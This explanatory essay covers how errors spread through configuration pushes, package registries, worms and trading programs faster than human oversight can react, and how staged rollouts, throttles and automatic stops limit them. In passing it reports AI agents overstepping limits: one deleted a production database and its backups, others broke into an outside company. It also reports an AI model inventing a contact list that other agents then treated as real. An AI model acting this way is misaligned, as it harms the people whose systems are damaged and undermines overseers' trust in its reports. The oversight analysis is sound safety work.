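# Agent errors that replicate through shared systems faster than humans can respond

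## How one error reaches many machines

On 12 June 2025, a policy change with several blank fields entered a database that Google Cloud uses to check its customers' requests. Google's systems copied the change to every region within seconds, and the program that read it crashed everywhere, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, a customer, reprinted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

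The mistake was ordinary, but it caused a worldwide outage because the underlying system is designed to give every region the same data at nearly the same moment. AI agents now write to such systems too, and their mistakes spread the same way a person's do.

An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or publishing files, with little or no human direction at each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. Whoever sets up the agent chooses how many times it repeats this loop before a person checks it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 695 incidents and concluded that this choice, not just the model, determines what a user can see, stop or undo when something goes wrong.

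A *shared system* is a service that many machines or agents read or copy from. One example is a package registry, which stores the components that other software installs (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python). Other examples are caches, which keep temporary copies of data close to its users; configuration systems, which send settings to running machines; and replicated databases, which hold the same records in several places. If an agent can write to one of these systems, a single mistake can spread to thousands of machines that the agent never touched.

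The agent itself can also be copied. Operators often run many instances from one specification, and Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw then appears identically in all of them, which has no real counterpart in a workforce of people who think independently.

### The oversight delay

How much damage a copied error does depends largely on the *oversight delay*: the time from the first bad write until the spread stops. It is a sum,

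$$D = t_{detect} + t_{decide} + t_{stop}$$

where the terms are the time until a person or monitor notices that something is wrong, the time to settle on a response, and the time for that response to take effect.

Google's outage gives a rough idea of the proportions. Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes. Within 10 they had found the cause and were preparing a switch to disable the faulty part of the program. The switch was ready at about 25 minutes and in place everywhere by 40. That makes roughly 2 minutes of detecting, 8 of deciding and 30 of stopping, so a perfect alarm would have saved 2 minutes out of 40. (The spread itself had finished in the first seconds. What the switch ended was the crashing, and the largest regions took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because so many restarting servers overloaded the database they all read from.)

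In other cases, the decision to respond takes the longest. Port scanning, unauthorised repositories and an outage all gave warning before OpenAI's agents broke into an outside company in 2026. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of any rule that turned such signals into an order to stop. Automatic systems can remove the decision step altogether. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues defined the reaction time of a defence against network worms as the time needed to detect the worm, pass the alert to every participant and activate the block. They included no time for a decision because they hoped to automate the whole response.

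Some actions happen too fast for any of the three. Wang and colleagues list a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

The damage done during a given delay depends on how the error spreads. Four patterns cover most cases, and an incident can shift from one to another. In the formulas below, $H$ is the number of machines affected. The examples are invented.

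### Push: every machine at once

In a push, someone writes a change to a central system and that system sends it to every machine, without waiting for any of them to ask. Each machine loads the change and begins to act on it. If the push reaches $N$ machines at an even pace over a time $R$, then

$$H = N \times \frac{D}{R} \quad \text{for } D < R, \qquad H = N \quad \text{for } D \geq R.$$

Suppose a company sends a faulty setting to 10,000 servers in 30 seconds. If an alarm goes off after 5 minutes, every server has already had the fault for at least four and a half minutes. Cutting the alarm time to 1 minute would shorten the outage, but the fault would still reach all 10,000 servers. Only a response within the first 30 seconds would reduce the number of servers affected, and an on-call engineer can't respond that fast.

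The usual remedy is to slow the push down. In a *staged rollout* the operator sends the change to a small share $f$ of the machines, waits, and widens it only if they stay healthy. The number hit falls to

$$H = f \times N$$

which for a first stage of 1% is 100 servers instead of 10,000.

This holds on two conditions. First, the wait after the first stage has to be longer than the oversight delay. If stages are a minute apart and the alarm takes five minutes, several more stages will have gone out before anyone knows about the fault. Second, the first stage has to trigger the fault. Google released the faulty program code region by region, starting on 29 May 2025, but this caused no failure because no policy then in force made the program run the bad lines. Two weeks later, a policy change that did make it run them went everywhere at once.

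### Pull: as fast as users fetch

A package registry works the other way round. An agent publishes a bad version, the registry lists it as the newest, and nothing further happens until somebody's machine installs or updates the package. Machines whose owners have fixed an older version do not take it. With $r$ downloads a minute and a share $p$ of them taking the newest version,

$$H = r \times p \times D.$$

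If a package gets 100 downloads a minute, 20% of them take the newest version, and the registry withdraws that version after 60 minutes, it will have been installed 100 × 0.2 × 60 = 1,200 times.

With a pull, installs grow in proportion to the delay. Withdrawing the package after 30 minutes limits it to 600 installs, and each minute saved prevents another 20. A slow human response therefore does less damage here than in the other patterns, at least for packages that few people use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a package that an AI model published to PyPI during a security test. It ran on 15 systems in about an hour, or one every four minutes. A package that build servers fetch thousands of times a minute would spread much further in the same hour.

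The formula treats $r$ and $p$ as constants, but they vary. Demand changes over the day, and a scheduled job that updates many machines together can make a pull act almost like a push.

### Self-copying: doubling until the targets run out

Some errors copy themselves from one machine to others, and each new copy does the same. The classic example is the computer worm, a program that copies itself across a network without human help.

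Agents can spread an error by copying text. One agent writes a false statement into shared notes, a second relies on it in its own output, and a third then finds the statement in two places. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how a single false claim spreads as agents reuse each other's context. It defines the group as having failed once adoption of the claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds in a row.

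If the number of bad copies doubles every $d$ minutes, starting from one, then

$$H = 2^{D/d}.$$

An error that doubles every 5 minutes has 64 copies after 30 minutes and 4,096 after 60. Cutting the delay from 60 minutes to 30 therefore reduces the harm 64-fold, whereas in a pull it would halve the harm. In general, halving the delay reduces the number of copies to its square root, and the faster the error doubles, the more harm each saved minute prevents.

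Doubling cannot go on for ever, since bad copies increasingly land on machines that already have one. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, give a short derivation. Let $a$ be the share of the $N$ exposed machines already hit, and let each bad copy reach $K$ new machines per unit of time at the start. Later on, only a fraction $1-a$ of those attempts finds a fresh target, so in a short time $dt$ the number of new cases is

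$$N\,da = (N a)\,K\,(1-a)\,dt.$$

Dividing by $N\,dt$ gives $da/dt = K a (1-a)$, and the solution is the *logistic curve*:

$$a(t) = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1+e^{K(t-T)}}$$

where $T$ is the moment at which half the machines are hit. The curve rises exponentially at first, with doubling time $d = \ln 2 / K$, then bends and flattens out as $a$ approaches 1.

For 10,000 exposed machines, one bad copy at the start and a doubling time of 5 minutes, the two formulas compare as follows.

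| Minutes since first bad copy | Simple doubling | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 512 | 487 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 2,906 |
| 75 | 32,768 | 7,662 |
| 90 | 262,144 | 9,633 |

It follows from the algebra that the simple formula overestimates the number of machines hit by about the same percentage as the share it predicts. If it predicts that 10% of machines are hit, its estimate is about 10% too high, which hardly matters. When half the machines are actually hit, its estimate is twice the true number, and soon afterwards it exceeds the total number of machines. In this example, stopping at 30 minutes instead of 60 reduces the number of machines hit by a factor of about 46, compared with 64 under pure doubling.

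Real outbreaks can stop doubling at a steady rate sooner. Slammer, a worm that infected database servers in January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, according to CAIDA, an internet measurement group. Ten minutes at that pace would have produced more than 10²¹ copies. The actual count was at least 75,000, and a lack of targets only partly explains the difference. The analysts' slides, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, show that growth fit the standard model well for roughly the first 40 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that after about three minutes, the worm's own traffic was filling the network links it needed to grow.

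Copying does not always produce exponential growth, either. The first version of Code Red, a 2001 worm that attacked Microsoft web servers, had a bug that made every copy try the same sequences of addresses. Staniford and colleagues describe its growth as linear, and it did not spread far.

Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads, especially early on. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like the corrected Code Red. After four hours, the average outbreak had reached 55% of the vulnerable machines, but a plan meant to cover 95 outbreaks in 100 had to allow for up to 80%. An overseer who plans for the average outbreak will be too slow fairly often.

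### Leftover copies: harm after the fix

Correcting the source stops new copies from leaving it. It does nothing about the copies already in caches, mirrors, backups and installed machines, each of which stays until it expires or somebody removes it. If owners clean up half of what remains in every period $h$, then of $C_0$ copies present at the time of the fix,

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

are still there a time $t$ later. Added up over the whole clean-up, they come to about $1.44 \times C_0 \times h$ of machine-time.

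Take the 1,200 installs from the pull example, and suppose half the remaining owners clean up every three days. After 3 days 600 bad copies remain, and after 12 days 75. The total is about 5,200 machine-days. During the hour before the registry acted, the same installs had accumulated only about 25. If the bad package does harm for as long as it stays installed, over 99% of that harm comes after the fix, and an incident report that closes when the registry removes the package misses nearly all of it. (If it does its damage once, at installation, the clean-up time matters much less.)

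Clean-up tends to be slow because it depends on many separate owners. Moore and colleagues note that owners took sixteen days to patch most machines exposed to Code Red, and that thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks.

Incomplete cleanup is more dangerous when an error copies itself, because a surviving copy can start the doubling again. The Code Red worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July 2001. According to Staniford and colleagues, machines with wrong clocks kept it alive until 1 August, when its code allowed it to resume, and it spread rapidly again.

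Agents add a new way for errors to outlast their correction, because they keep notes and act on them. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat, OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Reid and colleagues report that agents then took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it. People repeatedly told them that the list did not exist, but the file and the agents' stored memories remained.

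An error can also spread in seconds. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) put a corrupted entry into the schedule of a smart-home service run by agents. By the time a late alert came, the entry had reached 15 of 81 tasks, and rejecting the faulty source then prevented none of the remaining wrong device commands.

### What attacks can teach about accidents

Much of the best evidence on fast copying comes from attacks, partly because outsiders can measure them more easily. Worms like Slammer probed addresses at random, including unused ones, so researchers could watch them spread from outside. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in Slammer's first half hour. When a mistake spreads inside a company's own systems, outsiders mostly rely on what the company chooses to publish.

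The argument for using this evidence is that a shared system treats a bad entry the same way regardless of who wrote it or why. For example, a registry serves the newest version to those who request it, and a replicated database copies blank fields the same way it copies full ones. The formulas above likewise don't include intent as a variable.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the accidental origin of a bad state in one agent from its spread to other agents and from recovery. It observes that an agent may be unlikely to invent a harmful shortcut yet quite likely to follow one that arrives as somebody else's established plan. Attacks provide evidence about spread and recovery, but almost none about how often agents make the first mistake.

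An accidental self-copying error will probably spread more slowly than the worst worms, because nobody is optimising it. Attackers, by contrast, choose fast routes. *Internet Quarantine* cites estimates that a worm with its targets picked in advance could reach as many machines in a few minutes as Code Red did in over a dozen hours.

Accidents can spread faster than attacks, though. Slammer took about ten minutes to reach 90% of vulnerable machines, while Google's blank fields spread worldwide in seconds. A worm has to break into each machine, but an operator's own change is already authorized and travels over channels built for speed.

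Accidental errors also differ from Slammer in how they can be stopped. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because it used a network port that carried little other important traffic. Moore and colleagues warn that filtering a commonly used port in the same way might have done more harm than the worm. Accidental errors usually travel on commonly used channels, mixed in with changes that people need. Whoever orders the stop has to accept blocking those changes too, and is likely to take longer to decide.

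Attackers often hide, so detection times for attacks will look too pessimistic for an accident that crashes servers and has engineers at work within two minutes. But they may be the better guide for accidents that cause no obvious failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent of Lovable, a service that builds apps from written requests, which wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out. The flaw went out in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. Nothing crashed, and the code came from the tool that was supposed to write it, so a scanner that looks for hostile code would have had little to find.

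## Network worms and trading programs, 1988–2014

Network operators and stock exchanges at first relied on people to stop runaway programs. They came to depend on automatic controls after outbreaks and crashes that did most of their damage before anyone could step in.

### The Morris worm

In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote the first worms, five programs that moved around a local network doing useful jobs such as posting announcements. According to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red*, researchers gave up the idea once they realised that a malfunctioning worm could have dire consequences.

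At 18:00 on 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student, released a 99-line program onto the internet. It reached several thousand machines. Morris had misjudged how often it should reinfect a machine that already had a copy, so copies piled up until the computers could do nothing but run them. At 00:34, six and a half hours after the release, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning that there might be a virus loose on the internet.

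Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and circulated fixes. Within weeks the US defence research agency DARPA was funding a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, so that experts could coordinate a fix sooner the next time. The plan was reasonable for a small network and an outbreak that lasted days, but it was based on the assumption that finding the fix was the slow part.

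### Code Red and Slammer

Microsoft released a patch for a hole in its web server on 26 June 2001, and the first version of the Code Red worm began using that hole on 12 July. The next day two analysts at the security company eEye received records of the attacks and analyzed the program overnight. All copies of this version tried the same addresses, and it did little harm. A nearly identical version that corrected this flaw appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, although the patch was already 23 days old and the analysts had understood the worm for most of a week.

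Moore and colleagues measured the spread by monitoring a large block of addresses that no real machine used, so any computer that repeatedly tried to contact it was almost certainly infected. They found exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30, with a peak of more than 2,000 new machines a minute. Their fitted logistic curve reaches its halfway point at 16:00, six hours after the start. Its growth rate is 1.6 per hour, which implies a doubling time of about 26 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by an overlapping group, gives a doubling time of 37 minutes.

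Owners could remove Code Red by restarting the computer, because it was stored only in memory. But an unpatched machine was soon reinfected, sometimes while its owner was installing the patch. At 16:30 a filter on a campus router, meant to relieve the congestion, cut off the researchers' main monitor, so nobody knows how long the peak lasted. When the worm resumed on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 machines by midnight. That was less than a quarter below the original number, and twelve days of patching presumably accounted for most of the drop.

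Slammer followed in January 2003. A patch had again been available, this time for six months. Slammer's doubling time was 8.5 seconds because it didn't have to wait for its targets to answer. It fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and each copy could send as fast as its network link allowed. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer before it could send itself. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy averaged 4,000 probes a second during the early growth, compared with roughly 11 for Code Red.

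Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings. At 37 minutes each that is ten hours, and at 8.5 seconds a little over two minutes. (Slammer took longer in practice, as its own traffic slowed it down.)

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Moore and colleagues concluded that this relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking it after half an hour would have saved no more machines. The researchers also pointed out that the continuing traffic made the worm easy to notice. If it had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and the copies would have stayed on the infected machines.

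| Worm | Machines infected | Doubling time | Spread | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Several thousand | No measurement | No measurement | First public warning after 6 h 34 min |
| Code Red, corrected version, 2001 | Over 359,000 | 26 to 37 minutes | Half in about 6 hours | Patch available 23 days earlier |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds at first | Over 90% within 10 minutes | Many sites filtering within an hour |

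### How fast a block must come

*Internet Quarantine* examines what any defence against a worm would have to achieve. Moore and colleagues ruled out prevention because they expected vulnerable software to persist, and patching because a patch takes days to write and test. That left containment, which means blocking traffic between infected and healthy machines.

The simulations modelled a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 2³² possible addresses and each infected machine sending 10 probes a second. A defence counted as fully effective if it kept the infection to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours, with 95% certainty. In the first set of simulations, every machine on the internet took part in the defence.

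"Internet Quarantine" (2003) compared two methods of blocking worms. Address blocking circulates a list of infected machines, and the networks that receive it ignore traffic from those machines. Content filtering circulates a pattern that identifies the worm, and the networks drop any packet containing it.

Address blocking worked only with a reaction time under 20 minutes. The figure can be recovered from the worm's growth rate. Each probe finds a vulnerable machine with probability $N/2^{32}$, so a copy that sends $r$ probes a second finds new victims at the rate

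$$K = \frac{rN}{2^{32}} = \frac{10 \times 360{,}000}{4.29 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00084 \text{ per second},$$

or one every 20 minutes. If the system blocks each copy sooner than that, a copy infects fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak dies out. If it takes any longer, each copy more than replaces itself, and given enough time the worm reaches every vulnerable machine.

Since the doubling time is $\ln 2 / K$, the limit is always about 1.44 doubling times. This is 53 minutes for a worm that doubles every 37 minutes, as the real Code Red may have done, and about 12 seconds for Slammer.

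Content filtering was effective with a reaction time of up to two hours, six times as long as address blocking allowed. One pattern blocks every copy, including those nobody has found yet, so the delay occurs only once rather than with each new copy, as it does with address blocking.

Faster worms left much less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, address blocking had to start within 3 minutes, or content filtering within 18, to hold the infection to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

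The earlier simulation assumed that everyone took part, which was unlikely. Moore and colleagues rebuilt it on a map of the real internet, drawn from routing records for the morning of the Code Red outbreak, with content filters that took two hours to respond. When 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept that share below 5%. A few providers can do more than thousands of customer networks because most traffic between any two networks passes through them. The top ten alone were on nearly 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

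Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep the infection below 18%, however fast they reacted, because the worm spread through the small share of paths they did not cover. A short oversight delay therefore does little to limit the damage if the stop leaves some routes open.

The two-hour figure is also optimistic because it assumes that a person or program can produce an accurate pattern from the first infection, and that every copy looks alike. If a worm rewrites itself for each victim, the filter needs a new pattern every time, and content filtering works no better than address blocking. A false claim that AI agents pass on in their own words would be hard to filter for the same reason.

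Moore and colleagues concluded that worm containment had to be automatic and begin within minutes, and they called building such a system a daunting task.

### Slowing the spread without recognising the worm

Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol looked for a response that needed no pattern. He observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to the few it has contacted recently. Limiting new contacts should therefore hinder a worm and hardly affect healthy machines.

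Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version. The program sits on each machine and checks every outgoing attempt to open a connection:

1. It keeps a list of the last five addresses contacted. A connection to any of these goes through at once.
2. If the list has a free place, a new address also goes through and takes that place.
3. Otherwise the attempt joins a queue. Once a second the program releases the attempt at the front, along with any others to the same address.
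4. If the queue reaches 100 attempts, the program blocks all further connections from that machine.

With the throttle in place, a person who opens several new sites at once waits a few seconds at most, while a worm fills the queue. Code Red, at 11 probes a second, would fill it in about ten seconds and reach some 15 addresses in that time, nearly all of them useless to it. In the laboratory, the throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in under a second.

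The limit of 100 was added to Williamson's original design, which only delayed connections. Moore and colleagues noted that delay alone could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every machine had it, but the worm would still grow exponentially. The limit makes the throttle an *automatic stop*, a mechanism that halts an activity when some measure crosses a set level, without waiting for a person.

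The throttle protects other people's machines from the one it runs on, so its effect depends on how many owners install it. Twycross and Williamson found that spread fell substantially when 75% of machines had the throttle. In the simple growth model, if three quarters of machines cannot pass the worm on, $K$ falls to a quarter of its value and the doubling time quadruples. Code Red's doubling time would have risen from 37 minutes to about two and a half hours, which might have given administrators time to respond, but Slammer's would have risen only from 8.5 seconds to 34.

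The throttle would not slow a worm that contacted less than one new machine a second, though such a worm would also leave people more time to react. A worse problem for other systems is that the method needs a clear difference in rate between normal and harmful activity, and a bad configuration change that goes to every server spreads at the same rate as a good one.

### The Flash Crash

Stock markets had an automatic stop before the internet did. After the crash of 1987, regulators introduced a trading halt for the whole US market. By 2010 it had taken effect only once, on 27 October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. It did not prevent the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

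The standard account of the 2010 flash crash comes from a joint report by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of trading records. The two accounts are not independent, because the regulators drew part of theirs from an early version of the paper.

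At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. This rule is safe only while volume reflects willing buyers. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, much of it from traders reselling contracts. A program that sells a fixed share of volume sells faster when volume rises, even if no one new wants to buy.

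The fall spread from futures to shares through ordinary trading, as some traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level.

The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to follow. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, described a drop of 12.75 index points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied. The contract, which had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, gained 6.4% in the next 23.

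Like the worm filters, the pause was fast but protected only what it covered, in this case the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling after it, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points at its worst, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

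Many people blamed the 2010 flash crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms made the crash worse but did not cause it. The firms were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before it moved. On a calm day this moves the price a few milliseconds early, but when everyone is selling it uses up the remaining buyers and pushes the price down further.

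### Knight Capital

Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, did comparable damage to itself by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives an unusually full account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It contained Power Peg, an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders endlessly if it was switched on.

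In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers a day. One technician failed to install it on the last of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

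The staged rollout gave no protection because the scheme did not start until 1 August. No order carried the reused setting during the rollout, so nothing triggered the fault on the server.

The first warnings came at 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began emailing staff about the router. The emails contained the words "Power Peg disabled", and the system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not generally read them.

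When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the exchanges. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or some 1,500 a second, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions. The losses brought the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

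Knight's senior staff noticed the problem early in the 45 minutes, when they saw large positions building up at the market's opening. They could not tell where the positions came from, because the account that held them also collected trades from other sources. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

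Knight Capital's engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. All eight servers now had the old Power Peg code, and more orders triggered it. Returning to the previous version is usually the safest response to a bad release, but here the previous version contained the fault. The engineers could have stopped the orders without diagnosing the fault by disconnecting the router.

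Knight had a $2 million limit on the account, but no program enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display such limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. Even at an eighth of that pace, with one server at fault, an enforced limit would have stopped the router in under ten seconds.

### Limits before a trade

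The SEC's market access rule already required Knight to have such a limit. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main parts from July 2011. A broker's systems must block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

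This is a form of *prior approval*, a rule that a person or a monitor must allow an action before it takes effect. No person could approve 1,500 trades a second, but a program can check each order against a preset limit before sending it.

Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them sufficient. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Knight had many checks on orders entering the router but too few on the orders it sent out. Comparing the two sets of orders would have exposed the fault. One control capped the price of an order, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. A price cap also does little to stop a program from repeating a reasonably priced order thousands of times.

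Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million over the events of August 2012, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Pauses and price bands

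Regulators responded to the Flash Crash with more automatic stops across the market. From June 2010, trading in a share paused for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. This rule acted only after a bad trade had moved the price, and in April 2013 exchanges began replacing it with price bands, which block trades at prices outside a set range. For most large companies, the range is 5% above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

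The market-wide trading halt also became more sensitive. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site.

It is unclear whether trading pauses help. The best-known evidence that they do is the five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010, after which the price recovered at once. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses, followed by an orderly reopening. They argue that a pause removes the advantage of trading first and gives buyers time to return together. But the 2010 pause is only one case, and the price was by then low enough that buyers might have come back anyway.

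The record of the price bands is mixed. Exchanges cancelled at least as many clearly erroneous trades under the bands as under the rule the bands replaced, although the bands were largely meant to prevent such trades. Pauses became rarer in the largest shares and more common in the rest. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, falling prices triggered the market-wide halt on four days. The fall did not go on to reach 13% on any of those days, which is encouraging, but nobody can say what would have happened without the halts. According to Law360's summary of the academic work, trading restrictions can achieve some of their aims but may also keep prices from reflecting new information.

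Another objection is that a halt can bring on the fall it is meant to stop. If the market is down 6% and trading will halt at 7%, anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to sell immediately, and these sales push the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China in January 2016, when a new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after 7%. The market went through both levels on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule that week. Share prices were already under pressure, so the halts may not have caused the whole fall, but on the second occasion the market fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening.

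The objection is strongest when traders can see the threshold coming and the halt is long. A seller loses almost nothing by waiting out a five-second pause, but may lose a great deal if the market closes until the next day. Worms do not react to an approaching filter, so operators can keep one in place as long as they like without speeding up the outbreak.

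## Configuration, caches and replicated data in the cloud, 2015–2024

By 2015 the largest internet companies were changing their systems so often that nobody could watch each change. They learned to release new programs slowly, starting with a few machines, but were less consistent about doing the same with settings and data.

### Why configuration went out at once

Configuration is the data a program reads to decide how to behave, such as a limit on requests or a list of features to switch on. A *configuration push* sends this data to running machines without changing the program's code. At Facebook, thousands of engineers updated the site's configuration thousands of times a day, and their mistakes were a major source of outages, according to *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015).

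Companies send configuration everywhere at once mainly for speed. CrowdStrike, whose Falcon program looks for attacks on customers' computers, released 10 to 12 sets of detection rules a day, because a rule that arrives late leaves customers exposed. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a congressional hearing that the company had not treated these rules as code because they were only configuration. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), every customer received them in one session. New versions of Falcon itself went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

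The distinction between code and configuration is weak from a safety point of view. A setting can make a program run code that has been unused for years, as Knight Capital's reused setting did in 2012. Some operators had already acted on this. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google service that checked new programs, configuration and data sets hundreds of thousands of times a day. Google still sent policy data with blank fields to every region within seconds in June 2025. Facebook tried new configuration on live machines before releasing it. According to BestHub, a site that summarises technical work, it used 20 machines first and then a full cluster.

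### How a staged rollout works

In 2020, Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote one of the fullest public accounts of a staged rollout. AWS (2021) attached it to a submission to the US standards agency NIST. In the process she describes, a colleague reviews each change, and no person has to approve it after that. Software then tests the change, installs it in stages and monitors the results.

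Each stage begins with "one box", a single machine or a similarly small unit that handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. If the box stays healthy for an hour, the change goes to the other machines in that area, usually no more than a third of them at a time. The change reaches the areas in waves. AWS had 24 regions at the time, each with several separate zones.

| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
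|---|---|---|
| 1 | One quiet region, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| 2 | One busy region, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

New code goes first to a quiet region, where a failure affects few customers, and then to a busy one, where customers are likely to use every part of the code. With further waits inside each wave, a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. Configuration changes follow the same procedure on a separate track.

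Throughout the rollout, the system monitors error rates, response times, processor load and other signs of health. If any crosses a set limit, it restores the previous version. The rollback has often started by the time the on-call engineer begins work. Rollouts do not start at night or at weekends, when a person would take longer to respond if the rollback failed.

The first box needs its own alarms because its errors barely change the region's overall error rate. If it handles 10% of the region's requests and the new code fails on 5% of those, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point, which may not trigger the general alarm.

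AWS can shorten the waits for an urgent security fix, but senior engineers must then review the change and people must watch the rollout.

### Finding the change to blame

An alarm during a rollout may have another cause. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had more than 300 rollouts a day, and more than one component changed in a day on about 45% of its clusters. Hardware faults and network glitches could also set off alarms. Stopping the wrong rollout delays good changes and leads engineers to ignore alarms.

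Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the monitor that Microsoft built to sort this out. It works in four steps:

1. It forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, based on the past 30 days, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.
2. It counts each fault as a vote against the components that changed on that machine beforehand, and as a veto for those that changed only afterwards. Faults soon after a change weigh most.
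3. It works out what share of the machines with the fault had received the change, and drops the suspicion if the share is under 80%.
4. It blames the component with the highest score, then decides whether the fault affects enough machines and customers to stop the rollout.

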